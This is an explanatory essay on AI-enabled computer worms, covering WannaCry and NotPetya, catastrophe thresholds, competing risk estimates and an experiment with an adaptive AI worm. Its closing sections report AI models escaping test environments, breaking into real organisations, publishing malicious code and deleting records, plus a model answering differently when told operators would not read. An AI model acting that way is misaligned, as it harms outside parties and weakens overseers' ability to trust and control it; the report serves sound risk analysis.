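# AI-enabled computer worms compared with other catastrophic cyber risks

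## Computer worms, ransomware and the attacks of 2017

A computer worm is malicious software (malware) that copies itself from one machine to the next without the attacker having to break into each one. Many worms have done little beyond spreading and clogging networks, but some lock or destroy the files on every computer they reach. Two worms of this kind, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck within seven weeks of each other in 2017. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the AI policy institute GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) judge that these may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. An AI-enabled worm would be one that a person builds with substantial help from an AI system, or that an AI system spreads by itself.

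On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing. Under its own safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has critical capabilities if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attack code for them with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only the goal.

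A worm built with such abilities might belong with the worst disasters that could happen through computers, such as attacks on power grids, payment systems or software that much of the economy shares. Whether it does depends on how much damage a worldwide worm could do, how likely a release is, and how well defenders could stop it. It also depends, more than one might expect, on what "catastrophic" means.

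### Flaws, exploits and payloads

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that gives an attacker an opening. The vulnerability central to the 2017 attacks was in a Windows feature for sharing files across a network, based on a design from 1983. It could let an attacker run commands on a computer that had the feature turned on. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and the exploit for this one was called EternalBlue. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it take different skills.

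Vendors fix vulnerabilities with a *patch*, a software update. A flaw the vendor does not know about is a *zero-day*, and no patch exists for it. Once the vendor learns of the flaw, it has to write a patch, and then millions of people and firms have to install it, which can take months. During those months attackers can still exploit the many machines that have not been updated, and both attacks of 2017 happened in this period.

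The exploit gets an attacker in, and the *payload* is the part of the malware that carries out the attacker's aim. A spyware payload copies out private information. A *ransomware* payload encrypts the victim's files so that only someone with the key can read them, then displays a demand for money. A wiper payload permanently destroys the data.

"Worm" describes how malware spreads, and "ransomware" describes what it does to the machines it reaches. People often conflate the two because WannaCry was both. The criminal group DarkSide used ransomware but no worm when it attacked the American company Colonial Pipeline. Many worms are not ransomware: Melissa flooded networks with traffic in 1999, Storm Worm gathered infected machines into a network that bombarded anti-spam websites, and Stuxnet broke centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. The worry about AI mostly concerns *data-damaging worms*,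 which encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on a large number of machines.

Worms also differ in whether they need the victim's help. ILOVEYOU, which reached some 50 million computers in 2000, spread by email and relied on people opening an attachment. A worm that needs no click spreads as fast as machines can find one another, but making one today takes an unusually good exploit. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it infects a machine without any action by the user, lets the attacker run code of their choosing remotely, gives administrator-level control or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems. Administrator-level control matters because malware with only an ordinary user's rights can scramble that user's documents, but with administrator rights it can often reach the backups as well.

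### From a leak to two worms

EternalBlue met all four conditions. It came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had it by 2012 at the latest. According to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code, and the agency then used the exploit for at least five years in surveillance and counter-terrorism. The flaw was a zero-day for most of that time. When Microsoft learned of it, about 400 million Windows computers were vulnerable.

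Before 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and many other NSA tools, which it then sold or published in stages. The agency warned Microsoft early in 2017, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online in what was, according to Virus Bulletin (2018), the fifth and most damaging of their leaks.

The leak looked manageable because the patch was already a month old. *ETERNALBLUE* (Ullrich, 2017), a note written that same day for a service that monitors attacks across the internet, explained that the service was keeping its public alert level at green because a patch existed. The note also pointed out that, oddly, Microsoft's March bulletin had listed the flaws as "not used in exploits", and the company had credited nobody with reporting them. An administrator who read the bulletin in March, with a dozen other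 updates to install, had little reason to guess that a spy agency had been using these flaws for years.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak. Security researchers had found a trial version in February that had no way to spread, but the May version spread using EternalBlue. From each infected machine, the worm searched the local network and, at random, the internet for other vulnerable machines and infected them. It reached some 230,000 computers in about seven hours. It spread to 150 countries, according to *US charges N Korean programmer with WannaCry, other massive cyberattacks*, a wire report in Eastern Mirror. The National Health Service in England was one of the best-known victims.

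Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, largely stopped WannaCry about seven hours into the attack, partly by luck. Before encrypting anything, the worm tried to load a web page at a gibberish address, and it went no further if the page loaded. Hutchins found the address and registered it for a small fee. After that the worm spread much more slowly and encrypted few new machines, though computers behind a firewall that blocked the address could still lose their files.

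Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it had a kill switch. The group may have wanted some control over the spread. Hutchins has suggested, from signs in the code, that the worm escaped before they meant to release it. The program also could not match a ransom payment to a particular computer, which fits that account and made paying pointless. The bitcoin addresses connected with the worm took in only about $250,000.

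US prosecutors hold North Korea responsible for WannaCry. They charged a programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*) and added two more defendants in 2021 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks*).

NotPetya followed on 27 June, ten and a half weeks after the leak and fifteen weeks after the patch. Its makers wanted to hurt Ukraine, with which Russia was in armed conflict. They compromised M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used, so the worm arrived inside software that its victims trusted. Within an organisation it spread by EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit from the same leak. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others,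 including those with Microsoft's patch. Victims saw a ransom demand, which was probably a ruse to make the attack look like ordinary crime. NotPetya was a wiper, and nobody could decrypt the files even if the victim paid.

Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya spread only within networks, not across the open internet. It still did harm outside Ukraine because corporate networks cross borders. The shipping company Maersk was infected through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation that ran M.E.Doc. The attack harmed dozens of unrelated companies, including Maersk's port terminals and FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express, according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*. The worm also hit many Russian companies. In Pennsylvania, the Heritage Valley health system lost access to patient lists, medical histories, examination files and laboratory records,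 according to the prosecutors' account reported by Good Morning America (2020).

In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors put the losses of three victims alone at nearly $1 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, 2020). As in the North Korean cases, these are charges, not convictions.

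The number of machines NotPetya infected is much less certain than its authorship. Halstead and Righetti calculate a total of about 670,000 by dividing an estimate of 500,000 infections in Ukraine by 75 per cent, the security firm ESET's figure for Ukraine's share of all infections. The 500,000 estimate came from an anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security vendor, who based it on what he had seen while helping several large companies recover, and Halstead and Righetti warn that it is hard to verify. The true total could be much higher or lower. WannaCry's figure of 230,000 has wider support, and Virus Bulletin gives it as a minimum.

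Neither number is large compared with those of earlier worms. ILOVEYOU reached perhaps seventy times as many machines as NotPetya. The 2017 attacks stand out for what the payloads did to the machines they reached and for how the attackers got their exploits. For a few weeks, anyone could use a tool that had taken one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies most of a year to develop, and two states built it into worms almost at once. Halstead and Righetti call this "an unusual natural experiment". They worry that a capable AI model could repeatedly give many people such tools, as the Shadow Brokers did once, and that these tools could exploit flaws for which no patch exists.

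### What counts as a catastrophe

AI policy has no agreed measure of catastrophe, but California wrote one into law with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first US legislation on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The Act requires developers of those models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

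The definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers harm from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributed. The incident must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

Halstead and Righetti summarise the money threshold as $1 billion of economic harm, which is a little looser than the statute. Their damage figures include lost revenue and the cost of cleaning up, while the Act counts only property, tangible or intangible. Wiped data plausibly qualifies, but a week of shipping orders lost to a competitor may well not.

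OpenAI's threshold is far higher. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The usual shorthand, more than $100 billion, slightly understates the economic threshold. In the footnote that defines the term, OpenAI says that its safeguards also address lesser harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size.

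OpenAI also uses the lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, and covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier document was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company therefore assesses the same model against two monetary thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 100.

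The gap matters for worms because the 2017 attacks fall inside it. Rough estimates put WannaCry's cost at $1 billion to $4 billion and NotPetya's at around $10 billion. Setting aside the question about property, NotPetya was a catastrophe by California's figure and WannaCry probably was too. The losses of just three NotPetya victims came close to that figure. Neither attack came near OpenAI's figure. A worm would have to do at least ten times NotPetya's damage to reach $100 billion, and at least twenty times to reach "hundreds of billions".

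If the threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in losses, worms are comparable to other catastrophic cyber risks, since at least one has already caused that much damage. But this is only a loose comparison, because the same class includes both a week of disruption at a few multinationals and a disaster two hundred times as costly. With a threshold of hundreds of billions, the claim is much more interesting but much harder to support, because it rests on estimates of a worm that nobody has ever released.

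Both definitions also cover harm to people. When a hospital loses its laboratory records, patients may be in considerable danger even if the financial cost is small. A worm that disabled enough hospitals could pass California's threshold by seriously injuring more than 50 people, long before it caused $1 billion in damage. To meet OpenAI's definition through harm to people, it would have to kill or gravely injure thousands. Halstead and Righetti estimate only economic losses, leaving out deaths and injuries, as well as political harms such as NotPetya's role in Russia's campaign against Ukraine, because these are harder to quantify. Any comparison of their totals with an attack on a power grid, where much of the harm might be to people, has to allow for this omission.

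### A tool, or a system acting alone

The scenario comes in two forms. In one, which the safety literature calls *misuse*, a person uses an AI model to find a vulnerability and write the exploit, then releases a worm that behaves much as WannaCry did. AI has changed who can build the worm, and perhaps how well it works, but the worm itself contains no AI. Halstead and Righetti estimate only this form, and they exclude worms that can change their own code after release.

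In the other form, an AI system carries out the attack itself. A person may release an *adaptive worm*, which uses an AI model to choose how to attack each machine it reaches. A worm could also arise without anyone intending it. An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want, and such a system might spread itself or its malware across other people's computers in the course of another task.

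The distinction has legal consequences. Under SB 53, harm of the required size counts as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The clause about expert help does not mention cyberattacks, so on a plain reading the definition would not cover a criminal who used an exploit from a chatbot to do $10 billion of damage, but would cover an AI system that ran the same attack unsupervised. That is a strange result, especially as the legislature's findings name AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that prompted the law.

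OpenAI's governance framework does not have this gap. Its "cyber offense" category includes making attacks easier for malicious people, and "loss of control" is a separate category with its own tiers.

The attacks of 2017 are a reasonable guide to what would happen after someone built a worm with AI and released it, because the malware would be of a familiar kind and would depend on a fixed set of ways in. Defenders could find those and close them, as Microsoft's patch did for the machines that had it. The attacks are a much poorer guide to an adaptive worm, which might try something else on the next machine.

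## Two views of how much AI-built worms matter

Researchers disagree about how much to worry about the simpler scenario, in which a person uses AI to build a worm that contains no AI itself. Halstead and Righetti think it stands out among the ways AI could help attackers. Johansmeyer (2026) argues in *Rewriting History* that the worst cyberattacks have been expensive but economies can absorb the cost, and that past attacks give little reason to fear something far larger. Johansmeyer studies cyber insurance at the University of Kent and previously spent seven years running a service that estimates insurers' losses from catastrophes. Both sides rely largely on the same list of past attacks, which Johansmeyer compiled.

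### GovAI's case for putting worms first

One of Halstead and Righetti's four reasons is that two past worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, may have cost more than any other cyberattacks. For comparison, they cite a 2020 review by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, in which the costliest incidents were the hacks of the US government's personnel office ($760 million) and the health insurer Anthem ($376 million). That comparison is now out of date. Johansmeyer puts the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, at $1.6 billion, which is within GovAI's range for WannaCry.

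They also argue that the 2017 attacks could have been much worse. A researcher found WannaCry's kill switch within hours, NotPetya's makers were targeting one country, and a patch was available before either worm struck. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions might have caused around $100 billion in damage. They add that this estimate is for 2017, and that the same worms might do less damage today because security has improved.

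Third, Halstead and Righetti expect that an AI model able to supply an elite exploit would help a worm's author much more than it would help a spy. Most serious cyberattacks need many different skills. A spy who wants a company's designs has to break into a particular network, navigate it, identify the valuable files and remove them unnoticed. An attacker who wants to break physical equipment also has to understand the equipment. Writing Stuxnet, an attack of this kind, cost at least several million dollars and perhaps tens of millions. The CIA's director in those years put the whole operation, including its human spies and replica centrifuges, at $1 billion to $2 billion. A worm's author needs to know almost nothing about the victims, so Halstead and Righetti see the elite exploit as the one main obstacle.

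Their evidence for this is suggestive, as they acknowledge. NSA analysts needed nearly a year to produce EternalBlue, while North Korea's programmers had an early WannaCry at least three months before its release. Nobody knows how many people worked on WannaCry, so the effort could have been from three person-months to about two person-years. The best additional evidence is EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the Shadow Brokers leak and used seven of the stolen NSA tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It had no destructive payload, and its developer shut it down within weeks, after the press noticed it. The developer's skill is unknown, but the timing fits the idea that worms follow exploits.

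However, anyone could download EternalBlue once it was public, and the experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed think there are about a million hobbyist hackers in the world. None of these hobbyists released anything as damaging as WannaCry in the weeks before most owners installed the patch. Two states did, and even the North Korean team made numerous errors. Building a working worm around a ready-made exploit evidently takes considerable skill, so an AI model that could only write exploits might still leave most amateurs unable to do so.

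The remaining reason is that many people would be willing to launch worms. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that reached thousands to tens of millions of machines. Some seem to have wanted widespread destruction, some wanted to show off, and for nearly a third of the worms the motive is unknown. Halstead and Righetti infer that such people are still inclined to launch worms but have lost the ability, and that AI could restore it.

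I would put less weight on this than they do, if "willing" means willing to destroy data. Only four of the 17 worms they examined damaged data, and only two of those, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, date from the years when individuals were releasing worms. Someone willing to clog the internet for a weekend may not be willing to wipe strangers' files. But there are perhaps a million candidates, and only one of them would need to be willing to do that.

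### What GovAI's scenario leaves out

Halstead and Righetti call their scenario narrow, and their figures do not cover the total risk from AI-enabled hacking. They consider worms that damage data, rely on an elite exploit and cause more than $1 billion in economic losses. They exclude worms that change their own code after release, as Conficker did in 2008, and worms that only flood networks or recruit machines into a botnet, a group of computers under an attacker's control. They also exclude attacks that cause physical damage, such as Russia's on the Ukrainian power grid, and espionage, such as the SolarWinds operation of 2020.

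They also leave out deaths, damage to health and geopolitical effects. The hack of the US personnel office shows how much this can matter. It compromised security-clearance data on millions of Americans, but counting only economic losses would put the harm at $760 million.

Counting only economic losses also affects the ranking. Worms rank first by dollar losses, and espionage could hardly rank high by that measure.

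Other omissions may make worms look less dangerous than they are. Expert reviewers told Halstead and Righetti that a worm might do comparable harm without an elite exploit, for example by changing itself to get past defences. Halstead and Righetti accept that AI could make such worms possible before it can produce elite exploits, but leave the question to later research.

### The record since 1998

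Johansmeyer, in *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, searched public sources for every event since 1998 that cost at least $800 million in 2023 dollars and hit a significant number of victims, and found 21. The list excludes the breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion, because it affected a single firm.

Halstead and Righetti count 17 of the 21 incidents as worms. Only two of these worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, came after 2009. Halstead and Righetti left out Stuxnet (2010) because they do not think it caused the required $800 million of damage.

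The 2026 version of the list has 24 events, which add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer has removed Stuxnet and added four events from 2023 and 2024, none of which was a worm: a mass theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, the attack on Change Healthcare, an attack on the car-dealership software company CDK, and the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a faulty software update rather than an attacker.

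Large cyberattacks were usually worms until about 2008, but worms have rarely been among them since. Halstead and Righetti trace the decline to better security. Most of the early worms spread by email, and in 2003 Microsoft introduced a spam filter that was catching more than 90 per cent of spam a year later. Google now claims its filters catch over 99.9 per cent. Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5 per cent to 90 per cent.

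Malware also began to take more work to write. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues, who estimated that the average piece of malware in their sample took about one person-month to develop in 2000 and about ten person-months in 2018. By the same method, ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a person-year of state-level skill, including the work on the exploits.

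### The trouble with the old damage figures

The costliest event on the list is SoBig, not NotPetya. SoBig was an email worm that distributed spam and clogged networks in 2003. Johansmeyer first estimated its cost at $65 billion, and the newer version gives $73 billion, or $37 billion in 2003 dollars. Inflation explains only about half of the increase, and the rest comes from a higher underlying estimate.

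That number is based on an estimate that the security firm mi2g published about twenty years ago without explaining its method. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, estimates of SoBig's cost ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Published estimates for MyDoom, which is almost level with SoBig on the list, also vary widely, from $4 billion to $38.5 billion.

Even more oddly, Johansmeyer set aside the FBI's $80 million estimate of the damage from Melissa as an outlier and used $1.3 billion instead. The man who released the worm agreed in his plea deal that it caused more than $80 million in damage. That figure is only a minimum, but it is one of the few here supported by a legal document.

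Johansmeyer acknowledges that the published estimates come with almost no information about methods, that many appear in "listicles" written to attract readers, and that he sometimes had to choose the best of several bad options. Halstead and Righetti are also sceptical of the data and call the SoBig and MyDoom figures substantial overestimates.

This matters very little for the claim that losses have stayed bounded, because the claim is stronger if the true figures are lower. Halstead and Righetti report that he picks high estimates partly for this reason.

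The choice of damage estimates matters a lot for the claim that cyberattacks have become *less severe*. Four of the figures, for attacks from 2001 to 2004 (SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen), follow mi2g and together make up more than half of the $356 billion. For recent events he tends to choose low estimates. He puts MOVEit at $1 billion, though published estimates go as high as $15.8 billion, and CrowdStrike at $1.7 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

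There are good grounds for rejecting the high estimates of MOVEit's losses. Johansmeyer points out in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that they multiply the number of stolen records by a standard cost per record. By that method, the reinsurer Wilton Re would have lost nearly 80 per cent of a year's premiums, but nobody reported such a loss. The SoBig estimate has never had a similar check, so part of the apparent fall in severity may come from closer scrutiny of the newer figures.

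Halstead and Righetti assume that dollar estimates are about equally exaggerated in every period, which I doubt. The fall in the number of worms is a much more reliable finding, because it doesn't depend on those estimates. Halstead and Righetti found independent evidence that many of the early worms infected hundreds of thousands or millions of machines.

If SoBig's figure is wrong, NotPetya was probably the costliest cyberattack ever, which GovAI's argument from precedent depends on. The most damage any cyberattack has done would then be about $10 billion, the sort of number Johansmeyer has in mind when he says the risk is exaggerated.

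### The case that losses are bounded

Johansmeyer prefers to compare cyber losses with those from natural disasters. In 2017 two states released destructive worms within weeks of each other. By his figures the two attacks together cost $16.7 billion, about a fifth of the cost of Hurricane Ida in 2021. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, nearly as much as all the cyber events on his list since 1998 combined.

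Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, disputes the idea that, because attacks cross borders so easily, one skilled hacker could take down the whole internet. He argues that damage to computers is easier to undo than physical damage, and in a later article he calls this reversibility a natural limit on losses. After a hurricane, by contrast, repair crews have to clear debris and reach tens of thousands of separate places. He concludes that governments should put more of their effort into fast recovery and insurance, since the losses from an attack depend largely on how long systems stay down.

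Johansmeyer uses "catastrophe" differently from people in AI policy. He uses it as insurers do, to mean a costly event with many victims, and his cut-off is $800 million. Twenty-two of his 24 events cost more than $1 billion in 2025 dollars. That is the monetary threshold in California's law, though the law counts only property damage. He can therefore call cyber catastrophes manageable while agreeing that about two dozen have happened. He would substantively disagree only with someone who expects a worm to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

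In Transformer's article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Halstead said that his team agreed with "the more cyber-chill takes", partly because the usual damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big". He noted that even very large attacks generally cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

This is consistent with the GovAI study, because worms can be the most worrying kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and still be a modest risk next to hurricanes. In the study's risk model, AI-assisted worms add billions of dollars a year in damage, while the average annual loss on Johansmeyer's original list is just under $12 billion. The GovAI survey, however, gave higher totals than the model.

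### Whether the past is still a guide

An obvious objection to Johansmeyer is that his record contains no year in which an amateur could get an elite exploit from an AI model. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, told Transformer more generally that nobody has used systems like these before, so there is no database to consult, and people may feel safer than they are.

Halstead and Righetti make a more specific argument from the same list. If filters and patches stopped the hobbyists, and AI lets hobbyists get past them, then 1998 to 2005 is a better guide to the world after AI than the quiet years since.

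Johansmeyer could answer that even the worst of those years was bearable. He puts the losses of 2003 at more than $130 billion, well below the cost of natural disasters in 2024, even with SoBig's inflated figure included. I think this is his strongest argument, but it relies mostly on attacks that were unusually easy to reverse. Thirteen of the 17 worms did not damage data, and Halstead and Righetti expect recovery from that kind of worm to be quicker and easier. NotPetya, by contrast, corrupted the parts of the disk that a computer needs to start up and find its files, and a Ukrainian official claimed that half of the computers it wiped in the country could not be recovered.

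Another reason for calm is that AI's effects may spread slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. This is less reassuring about worms than about most of the economy, where firms take years to reorganise around a new tool. A lone attacker can adopt one without going through procurement or retraining staff, while defenders such as hospitals and shipping companies have to do both. Kapoor and colleagues also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, which is close to Johansmeyer's advice.

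Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) don't fully support either view in *A Mythos moment?*, a July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. They write about the financial system rather than worms, and the views are theirs, not the bank's. They find that the most advanced models make attacks faster, larger and more complex but also strengthen defence. Because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in, tools that make it easier to find a way in can favour attackers even if both sides adopt them at the same speed. They say the balance in the medium term depends on who has access to the best models, who can afford the computing power, and what each side stands to gain.

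They cite early data showing that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Reports of critical vulnerabilities across all software rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April. They warn that these counts also reflect growth in the software industry and the security profession. It is hard to say whether the increases are good news, because vendors can fix the flaws that defenders find, but attackers can still use those flaws against anyone who has not installed the fix.

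The UK government's AI Security Institute ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each took over the whole network in some attempts. Halstead had told Transformer that the tasks in a cyberattack were very diverse and that AI systems would struggle to carry them out on their own. The result matters for GovAI's case because Halstead and Righetti's third reason for singling out worms is that a worm needs one hard skill and espionage needs many. A simulation is easier than a real network with people defending it. Still, if models are acquiring the whole range of skills, worms become more likely because the amateur's next step gets easier, but they also stand out less because other attacks get easier too.

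### Damage, likelihood and defence

The two sides disagree about whether $10 billion is near the most damage a worm could do. Johansmeyer thinks the events of 2017 look like the extreme case, while Halstead and Righetti think both worms fell far short of what they could have done. This can't be settled from the historical record, because every data-damaging worm released on a modern economy has had something limiting its damage. Any larger figure has to be extrapolated, and Johansmeyer distrusts extrapolation from so little data. He is criticizing insurance scenarios that run into the trillions, but his objection also applies to GovAI's $100 billion. Neither side's totals include deaths, so both could be wrong about a worm that did most of its harm in hospitals.

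On likelihood, the two views differ over why there have been so few worms since 2017. Johansmeyer credits the growing maturity of computer security. Halstead and Righetti accept that security improved, and add that a shortage of elite exploits now stops people from building worms. Both explanations predict very few worms while exploits are scarce, so the record since 2017 doesn't favour either. Their predictions would differ only if exploits became cheap.

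Halstead and Righetti themselves also raise the possibility that Russia, and less probably North Korea, had elite exploits of their own in 2017 but saved them for spying. They would have used the leaked exploits because those would soon be useless anyway. In that case AI would change little for states, and most of the added risk would come from individuals and small groups.

Timing matters most in the argument over defence. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told Transformer that AI will favour defenders in the long run, because both sides can find flaws but only the defender fixes them. He imagines tools that catch bugs before a product is released, perhaps within ten years, and called the period before then "kind of scary". Johansmeyer's emphasis on recovery makes most sense if that period is short or the attacks in it are mild. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which side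 AI will help more, and expect the answer to change over time.

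## The concern that AI systems could run such attacks on their own

Halstead, Righetti and Johansmeyer disagree about worms that a person writes, releases and leaves to run. Some other researchers think the scenario would be most serious if the attacker were an AI system. Defenders could limit WannaCry by blocking its only way in, but an AI system that tries something else whenever an approach fails might be much harder to stop. If nobody is directing it, there may also be nobody to arrest or negotiate with.

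This concern combines three questions about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users want. The first is whether an attacker can get a model to help. The second is whether an agent, an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision, will recklessly break into computers while doing a legitimate task. The third is whether a misaligned AI would attack on purpose because the damage served its own aims.

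A model that refuses every criminal's request may still act recklessly when its own developer gives it a hard task. A worm that carries an AI model can run for weeks without human direction and still be a case of misuse, because the model is doing what the person who released it wanted. A company cannot prevent such a worm by training its own models to behave well if the criminal uses an altered version of another developer's open-weight model.

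### A worm that adapts to each machine

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm with an AI model inside it and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network included Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and the researchers gave the machines weaknesses that are common in real corporate networks. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human help. On average the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. In the longest chains, the copies reached a seventh generation. (Guan and colleagues put the share of the network exploited at 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure matches the share of the vulnerabilities identified.)

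The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The model ran on machines inside the network, so no AI company could have cut the worm off by closing an account or refusing a request. The experiment is good evidence against earlier researchers' judgment that models of this size were too weak to pose much of a threat.

Guan's worm spread through ordinary weaknesses that differed from machine to machine, which gives some support to the reviewers who told Halstead and Righetti that a harmful worm might not need an elite exploit. Three of the flaws it used became public only after the model's training had ended. Guan and colleagues infer that such a worm might exploit a newly announced flaw within days, before many organisations had installed the patch.

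They also make the broader claim that an adaptive worm would spare attackers a choice. Until now an attacker could pay skilled people to tailor an attack to one valuable target, or release a worm that reached many machines cheaply but worked only on those with a particular flaw. An adaptive worm could tailor its attack to each machine it reached, and since it would run on other people's computers, each new infection would cost the attacker nothing.

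The experiment is much less informative about the defended internet. The researchers supplied the weaknesses, many of which a well-run company would have fixed. They also deliberately left out features that would make the worm harder to detect, so the results give little idea of how it would fare against an alert security team. The worm took a week to reach about 20 machines, whereas WannaCry spread worldwide in hours. The comparison is rough, since Guan's worm had only 33 machines to infect, but a worm that has to work out each attack gives defenders time that WannaCry did not. The study measured how far the worm spread and how it got access, but did not report on damage to data.

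Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining AI-driven threats are "no longer theoretical". This is fair if it means that the parts can work together, but an overstatement if it refers to a worldwide outbreak. They withheld details that might help someone copy the work, told the Canadian government about it before publication, and are setting up a process for vetted researchers to see those details.

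### Break-ins during tests

The evidence on recklessness comes mostly from accidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to get out of an isolated test environment and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the break-in.

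A fourth case emerged in August, and the company widened its search to 481 million records without finding another as serious. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a configuration mistake.

The case that most worries Anthropic involved Mythos 5, a successor to the Mythos model it announced in April. The model published malicious code in a public library that most Python programmers use to install software, and 15 outside systems installed it before the library removed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new software. One of the systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

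Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped once it had identified the system as real in its reasoning. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic attributed these events mainly to faulty test environments and said the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It revised that view on 9 September in a longer assessment, which judged the behaviour misaligned (Anthropic, 2026). The company now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning. It also found them reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when doing so might cause harm.

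The experiments on Mythos 5 are the best reason to accept the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies labelled 79 per cent of them as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic then reran the model from points midway through the incident, adding signs that the internet was real. Adding them just before the model settled on its plan made its reasoning far more likely to mention that the target might be real, but the model took out-of-bounds actions about as often as before. It abandoned its original route to publishing the code only when a line of text stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet.

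Anthropic found no attempt in the four cases to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. However, when researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 run to ask whether its actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility about 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic calls the effect small. It suggests that the model's answers depended on who would see them, although this is not the same as concealing the attack.

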